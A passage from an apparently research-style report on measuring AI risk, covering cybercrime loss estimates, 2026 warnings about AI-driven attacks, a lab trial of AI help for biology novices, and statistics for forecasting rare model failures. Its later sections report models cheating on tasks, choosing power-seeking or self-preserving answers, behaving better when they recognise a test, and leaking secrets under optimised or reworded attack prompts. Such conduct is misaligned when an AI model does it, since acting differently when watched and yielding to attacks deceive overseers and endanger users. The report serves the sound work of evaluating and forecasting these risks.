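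0.43 × 0.16 × £8,260 ≈ £568, or about $726 each

Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this figure by 3 to cover each firm's other incidents, by 1.43 million for the number of British employers, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. The result is about $180 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

The factor of 3 is a guess, as they acknowledge. If the worst incident were the only costly one, this part would be $60 billion. The businesses that had been attacked reported about 20 attacks a year on average, so if every attack cost as much as the worst, this part would be $1.2 trillion. The survey also took cost data from fewer than 80 large firms, so a single giant company in the sample could shift the average considerably.

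For individuals, the starting point is a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who had lost an average of $49 each to six kinds of cybercrime. The calculation adjusts this for inflation, divides by 0.30 because the six crimes made up about 30% of cybercrime against individuals, and scales it to the world:

$49 × 1.25 / 0.30 × 267 million adults × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

Lukosiute and colleagues also give a share of 14% for 2024, by which time investment scams had grown enormously. Dividing by 0.14 would raise this part to about $440 billion and the total to about $740 billion, still within their interval.

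The last $100 billion is spending on defence. Market researchers put global cybersecurity spending in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. The estimate includes half of a $200 billion figure, assuming the other half paid for repairs already included under businesses. The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

As a rough check, Lukosiute and colleagues scaled up the FBI's 2024 figure. The world total is $16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8, or about $630 billion, if victims report 10% of losses, and about $70 billion if they report 90%. Losses of hundreds of billions of dollars a year are therefore plausible, but the estimate is no more precise than that. For this reason, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat the estimate as an order-of-magnitude reference point and the FBI's figure as a lower bound.

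They also use the $500 billion as a baseline without AI, which is not quite right. The British survey dates from 2025, when criminals had been able to use chatbots for more than two years, so the figure already includes any increase those tools caused.

If AI raised cybercrime by 20%, the extra harm would be about $100 billion a year, but this increase would be too small to detect in an estimate whose upper bound is ten times its lower bound. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore recommend watching for more specific signs, such as AI-generated code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in how many workers scam operations employ. A standing panel of experts would then assess these signs together.

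### Incident databases and company reports

Public catalogues such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor include accidents, which crime statistics leave out, and draw heavily on news reports. One example is the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. These collections are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but not how often, because nobody counts the times AI systems work properly. An aviation regulator, by contrast, can divide crashes by flights. If the entries in an AI database double in a year while use of AI triples, harm per use has fallen by a third, but a chart of the entries would look alarming. The number of entries also rises when journalists take more interest in AI.

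AI companies can see misuse directly, because criminals send requests to their models. Anthropic has studied which of these users pose the highest risk. The best clue used to be the techniques they asked a model for, but the company expects the software that attackers build around the model to matter more. This software lets the model carry out one stage of an attack after another. Anthropic cites a cyber-espionage campaign that it disclosed in November 2025 as an example. A count of blocked accounts would give that campaign no more weight than an amateur's request for a password cracker.

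Companies' counts of misuse also rise when their detection improves, and fall when attackers switch to models that nobody monitors. A company that blocks an account usually can't tell how much damage the user would have done, or whether they carried on with another tool.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. Attackers ran software designed for testing an organisation's defences, using cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). Some of the attacks broke into systems or knocked services offline. The centre stressed that the attacks exploited old weaknesses, such as guessable passwords, at a new speed. UA.News' *UK cyber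 centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the rise coincided with the release of free testing tools of this kind, including Artex and Cairn.

These reports are better evidence of AI's role than the loss figures, because investigators examined the attacks and identified the tools. They also allow a partial check on the NCSC's forecast, in its assessment of the threat to 2027, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. The volume did increase, but the attackers in the autumn got in mostly through weak passwords and exposed services rather than missing fixes.

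The NCSC's own statistics, which end in August 2026, show no such rise. The centre counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to that month, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), compared with 204 the year before and 89 the year before that (Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*, 2025). But The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported the centre's chief executive as saying during 2026 that it was still handling four such incidents a week. At that rate, the count would reach 80 in 20 weeks. A change in what the centre counts seems likelier than a real fall in incidents, and a forecaster could learn nothing about AI from a trend line through the three annual figures.

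Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month up to June 2026. Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* gives 212 for July, 235 for August, 303 for September and 830 for the first 16 days of October. The daily rate in October was about five times September's.

It is hard to say how much of this rise is due to AI, because the regulator's count does not separate out attacks that involved AI tools. *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, reports that many of the attacks probably did. It also notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, each of which may then file a report. A private institute counted only 193 incidents in October, though that was still 138% more than in September, according to TRT Haber's *Financial Times* summary. An analyst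 quoted there found that Japan had about half as many cases as the United States from January to September, but 43% more in October. Attackers could have aimed the same AI tools at American companies, so something particular to Japan must have contributed, such as weaker defences or a few shared suppliers.

The trend also depends on which series is used. Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* shows that breaches of all kinds fell from 21,007 to 19,417 in the year to March 2026. Many of those cases involved hospitals and pharmacies giving documents to the wrong person.

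The FBI has warned that hackers have been using AI tools since at least October to carry out several stages of their intrusions with little human involvement. Their targets included critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. Officials suspect that hackers linked to China used Artex to break into several government systems, which China denies.

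Together, the warnings are strong evidence that AI has increased the number of attacks, but much weaker evidence about damage. The FBI published its last two annual totals in April, so its loss figure for 2026 will probably not arrive until spring 2027. If that figure is far above the projected $26 billion, AI will be a leading possible explanation, but losses also grew by 64% in 2021, when chatbots played no part.

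### From small events to large ones

The worst AI disasters people worry about are larger than anything on record, so forecasters would like to infer their frequency from that of smaller events. This works for asteroids. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can model how frequency falls as energy rises and extend that relationship to impacts nobody has seen. They then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

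The relationship often used for such extrapolations is a power law:

N(x) = N₀ × (x / x₀)^(−α)

Here N(x) is the yearly number of events of size x or larger, N₀ is the number of size x₀ or larger, and α sets how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the relationship is a straight line.

Suppose 100 cyberattacks a year each cost at least $1 million, and we want to know how often an attack will cost at least $100 billion, which is 100,000 times as much. If α is 1, the formula gives one every 1,000 years. If α is 0.8, it gives one every 100 years, and if α is 1.2, one every 10,000 years. With 100 attacks to fit, the standard error of α is about α/√100, or 0.1, so a 95% interval around 1 runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. The forecast is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 100, even if the power law is exactly right.

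Estimating how often large events will happen from a fit to smaller ones may well give the wrong answer. The record must include every event above the smallest size used in the fit, and cybercrime records don't, since most victims don't report the crime and large losses may be more likely to become public. The events must also be independent, which they aren't when one cloud provider's failure produces many reports. Finally, the same process must produce both small and large events. A thousand chatbot errors in legal documents are little help in estimating how often an AI system would escape its operators' control. A catastrophic attack on the American power grid would cause about 10,000 times as much disruption as any grid attack so far, according to a study by Matthew van der Merwe listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*. Stealing a customer database takes different skills from keeping 100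 million people without power for a week, so the frequency of such thefts is a poor guide to the frequency of such blackouts.

Forecasting from past incidents depends above all on their rate staying steady. Asteroids arrive at much the same rate from one century to the next, but attackers adapt to defences and get better tools. AI agents that can hack have been widely available for a few years at most, and attackers replace them with better ones every few months.

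El Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026) breaks down the Japanese breaches by size. In September, five breaches affected more than a million people each, and one of those affected more than 10 million. In the first 16 days of October, 22 breaches affected more than a million people each, and four of those affected more than 10 million. The shape of the curve barely changed, since breaches ten times larger were about five times rarer in both months, which makes α roughly 0.7. But a forecaster who had fitted the September data would have expected about three breaches of more than a million people in those 16 days, far fewer than the 22 that occurred.

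The method still fails when the curve is refitted to the October data, because the new curve implies a breach of more than 100 million people about every three weeks in a country with fewer than 130 million inhabitants. The actual frequency must drop below the curve somewhere before that size, but the breaches recorded so far do not show where.

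## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices, and what forecasters expected of it

Forecasters of biological risk have no AI-assisted pandemics to count, but they can test by experiment whether AI helps people with one step towards causing a pandemic. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, then compare how many in each group succeed at a task. The group without the model shows how many would have succeeded without AI, a comparison that crime statistics don't provide.

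By early 2025, models had begun to outscore specialists on written tests of biology. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). But written tests don't involve handling living cells, so Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial to see whether models could help beginners with the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

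### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The 127 who took a reasoning test averaged 115, compared with a general average of 100. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen dangerous requests.

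From late June to late August 2025, the participants had up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks, had to find their own methods, and could try each task as often as they liked. Three "core" tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

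### Results

Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core tasks, and four of the 77 with AI did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
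| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring a quantity of RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

On the main measure, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

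The other measures suggest that AI helped modestly. People with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group passed that task, compared with 63% of the internet group. That difference is statistically significant on its own (P = 0.025), but the researchers did not adjust for testing five tasks. If AI made no difference to any of them, there would still be about a 23% chance of at least one significant result. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones.

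Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. The interval is wide, but its upper end is useful to risk forecasters because it makes a fivefold or tenfold effect on the average novice very unlikely with the AI models tested.

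Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks underestimates how many participants completed all three. If success at each task were independent, about 1% of the internet group and 2% of the AI group would have done so, but the actual rates were several times higher. This is partly because participants had to pass the cell-growing task before they could attempt the virus task, but it also seems likely that the same few able people kept succeeding. An estimate of the risk from novices should therefore give more weight to the most able of them than to the average.

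### What the trial could have detected

The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and 1.282 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The planned rates give 72 people per group, close to the 75 that the researchers aimed for.

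The tasks were much harder than expected, and the internet group's success rate was only 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with this baseline, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. Reliably detecting the doubling would take about 440 people per group, by the formula above.

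An effect limited to exceptional people would be even harder to detect. If AI enabled one novice in a thousand to do something that none could do before, a group of 77 would have only a 7% chance of including such a person, but a million novices would include about a thousand.

### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. The participants' views give this some support. Both groups named YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. As the weeks passed, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

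Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In that case, better models could remove much of the obstacle even if users' manual skills did not improve.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this on the DNA task, using the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but only 12 of them completed the task. That 21% success rate made practical skill look like the main barrier. According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested the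 right materials along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a workable plan in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%.

If better advice had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because those who found a workable plan despite bad advice were likely more able than the rest. Still, the reanalysis weakens the case that a lack of practical skill alone held the novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most.

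The users may be partly responsible for the result. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and those who used the models more heavily did not do significantly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Trained people might benefit more from the same model.

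### What forecasters had predicted

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute, which had already surveyed experts on AI and biological risk in 2025, asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for the share of each group that would complete the core tasks:

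| | People | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The remaining 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The trial was too small to measure a modest uplift, but it was large enough to show that the forecasts for the AI group were too high. If that group's true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.3%. The forecast of 12% for the internet group was more consistent with the result, since five or fewer successes among 76 people would happen about 9% of the time at that rate.

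The virologists made a different mistake from the others. They greatly overestimated what beginners could do in eight weeks, but the ratio of their two medians is 1.3, close to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task. (This ratio is not quite the uplift that a typical virologist expected.) People who have done this work for years may forget how hard it is to start. If so, their misjudgment of the beginners is a poor reason to dismiss their opinion of AI.

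The groups are too small to safely conclude that superforecasters are better at predicting such trials. None of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The closest to significance was the gap between virologists and everyone else on the AI group's success rate (P = 0.065). When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the ranking of the three groups stayed the same more than 75% of the time, so there is still a fair chance that a different sample would have produced a different order. All the forecasts also concern one trial, so one surprise, such as the difficulty of the DNA task, affected everyone's score.

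Forecasters expected too much of AI in this trial, and the superforecasters came closest. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, forecasters gave too low a probability to the scores AI actually achieved on tests, and the experts did better than the superforecasters. Both errors are understandable if models' test scores rise faster than their usefulness to beginners. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments, so some of the overestimate in this trial may have nothing to do with AI.

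### From measured skill to estimated risk

The forecasters surveyed also estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Both attacks and laboratory accidents counted. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the figure fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The trial may not explain all of these changes, because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers. Their estimates also moved much closer together, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate.

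Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters how they would estimate the risk if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and found a large effect. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%, little more than double. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

A simple model accounts for these numbers. Suppose the total risk has a part B that doesn't depend on novices' skill and a part N that rises in proportion to it:

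risk = B + N × k

where k is the AI group's success rate divided by 5%. The forecasters' answers give B + N = 0.3% and B + 5N = 0.7%, so N is 0.1% and B is 0.2%. For a success rate of 50%, k is 10 and the model predicts 1.2%, close to the 1.3% that the forecasters gave. They need not have reasoned this way, and the medians are too coarse to rule out other explanations. But their answers fit the view that novices account for about a third of the present risk, and that the rest comes from sources such as laboratory accidents, trained scientists and states.

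The novices' share is small partly because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that a seven-step plan with a 50% chance of success at each step has less than a 1% chance of succeeding overall (0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%). Making one step certain would double the chance, but only to about 1.6%. The risk also depends on the number of attempts, and few people want to cause a pandemic, however skilled AI makes them.

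Another possible explanation, that forecasters doubted success in the trial would carry over to the real world, seems to explain less. Most of them thought that success at the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to complete a full virus-making procedure. After seeing the result, they lowered their estimates of novices' ability to complete that procedure by much more than their estimates of the chance of an outbreak. The result's effect on their forecasts therefore weakened mostly between being able to make a virus and causing a disaster with one, and a larger trial would provide little evidence about that step.

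### How far the result applies

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Active Site supplied the materials and the laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of taking one virus from start to finish. The virus they produced is thought to be simpler to make than influenza. Success in the trial would therefore overstate a novice's ability to do harm. But the trial could also understate it, because a determined person could spend far more than 156 hours, might work with others, and could get help from specialised software built around a model.

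The participants were also beginners, and for many threats what AI adds to a trained person's ability matters more. METR notes that trials of experts will be much harder to run, since expert teams are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT on working researchers, who use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. That suggests physical work limits experts as well, though the report doesn't measure how much AI would help them with a dangerous task.

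The age of the models is a more obvious limitation. The best of them were about a year and a half old by December 2026, and companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. METR says the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and preparing its release. METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests can still be trusted. That would work for a model whose safeguards the company can tighten later, but not for one that anyone can download and keep.

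### Later evidence

Studies of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices took written biology tests or did programming tasks, again mostly with models from 2025. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that on one virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for leading experts and 55% to 61% for recent models working alone. The novices scored about half as high as the models alone, even though the test involved no laboratory work.

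*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies from 2023 onwards, lists only two laboratory studies besides Active Site's trial. One had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. The other had ten, and its results tended to favour AI, but it was too small to be conclusive. The September review still relies on Active Site's trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory, and no trial of comparable size with 2026 models appears to have been published.

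Active Site intends to repeat its trial. After learning the first result, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their forecasts for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%, although the first trial's result, four successes in 77, is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. They may have overcorrected, and they made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures to bad advice that newer models no longer give, which is a reason to expect more than 7%. A result near 25% would also test whether the forecasters raise their estimate of the risk to 0.7%, as they said they would.

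## Predicting rare model failures from small tests

Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, but a developer can cheaply send a model thousands of queries and count how often it misbehaves. Even these tests are tiny compared with real use, because people send language models billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one query in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million queries would probably include no such query, while ten billion queries in real use would include about 100.

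### What a clean test rules out

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent test queries without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Applied to a model with a billion uses, it gives:

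| Test queries, all passed | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures this permits in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 100 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true number could also be zero. A small test with no failures can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails a million times in a billion uses, nor can it show whether a safety measure worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a model to avoid one security flaw in the code it writes. Two thousand runs typically showed no failures either before or after the training. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had made the flaw rarer.

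### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring how likely it is to cause a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. A query's "elicitation probability" is the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for, which is 0.1% in this example. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model's output probabilities.

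The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. It then looks at the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries scoring above ψ, falls in a straight line:

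ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The fit gives a (a negative number) and b. The score that one query in n exceeds is the one at which S equals 1/n, so

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

and converting back gives an elicitation probability of exp(−exp(−Q(n))). This is the forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

For an invented example, suppose the fitted line gives the worst query in 100 a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 a 1 in 1,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 0.6:

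| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ = 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ = 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹·⁸ = 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁰⁸ = 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁶⁵ = 22% |

A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have shown no failures, yet the forecast is that a million queries would include one that causes a failure about one time in five. The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen failure probability. It also helps to estimate the chance of at least one failure in n uses, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability of failure on use i. This chance can be high even if every pᵢ is low.

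### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They forecast from 100 to 1,000 queries to between 10,000 and 90,000, and up to 500,000 for the chance of at least one failure. They compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. These are the average errors, converted from logarithms into factors:

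| Forecast | Straight-line tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50× | 250× |
| Share of queries above a danger level | 6–7× | 2,000–11,000× |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | 20× | 300× |

The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 50-fold, so some of the remaining forecasts were wrong by factors of thousands. In many of those cases, the forecast and the true probability were probably both tiny, since the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average. The straight-line method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and its tendency to overestimate is the safer bias.

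A second experiment used ordinary instructions that set a model up as, for example, a sales or health assistant. It forecast how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of these instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no instruction in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The bell curve's error in those cases was not much worse, at 18 points.

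These experiments extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 or less in most cases. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to remain accurate at that scale, but they could not test it.

### Cheaper measurements of each query

Most of the original experiments tracked the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same harmful information in many ways. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They make a model less safe by altering its internal activity, collect its harmful answers, and weight each by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each one, the original's rate is 0.2 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needs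 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting.

The results also show how much testing a single answer per query can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once using its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues fed their estimates into an extreme-value forecast, which predicted the worst cases among unseen queries well. But the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, so this is little evidence of how well the forecast would extrapolate to a billion queries.

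Reichherzer and colleagues make failures common by reversing the effect of a model's safety training, then calculate how often the failures would occur with the training in place. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. Their method is far more accurate than extrapolating across queries, but it only estimates how often a model fails on prompts the tester has already chosen. Both methods need access to the model's internal workings or output probabilities, which outside testers of commercial models often lack.

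At still lower rates, even choosing the best estimator is hard. Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. One method had less bias, but another that tended to overestimate scored better when the rule penalised underestimates heavily. A safety team worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the second.

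### Queries that the test lacks

The extrapolation assumes that test queries resemble those in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum show that it can fail even when both come from the same source. In one experiment, users try to make a model reveal a password, and 0.32% of their messages contain text optimised to break its defences. A test of 44 messages usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The line fitted to the test then reflects only ordinary messages and can badly underestimate the worst case. As with power laws fitted to past incidents, the rare cases may come from a different process than the common ones.

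The same problem appeared with real conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum used messages marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in only a third of cases, but they had used one model and one instruction to generate the queries about each substance, so the queries were probably much more alike than those of real users.

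Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to fail more predictably. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made leaks much rarer. But when they left out a safeguard in the training, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%, so a more predictable model isn't necessarily safer. They have tried the method only on models much smaller than the leading ones.

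OpenAI has addressed the mismatch by testing new models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. Across about 1.3 million conversations, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the failure rate after release. Where a failure rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, and its largest error was 21-fold.

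Replaying conversations makes a test more representative but does not remove the limit set by sample size. The study aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 0.003%, which is the 3/n limit for 100,000 conversations without a failure. A failure with a rate just below that would occur almost 30,000 times in a billion uses.

### Users who adapt

Jones and colleagues also assume that users do not change their queries in response to the model's answers, but attackers do. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. In one case, the most effective rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A forecast based on random queries will therefore understate how often someone who tries several wordings and keeps the best can get a harmful answer.

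Repeating a query without rewording it has a similar effect. A query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success has a 63% chance of working at least once in 10,000 attempts. Once an attacker finds a wording that works, others can copy it, so failures are no longer independent.

### Models that recognise a test

These predictions also assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which has become harder to defend. In OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, a model asked whether it was being tested identified standard safety tests as tests 98.9% to 100% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. There is evidence that this recognition can change behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, according to Transformer's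 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.

Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one artificial task, so the effect may differ in size on other tasks.

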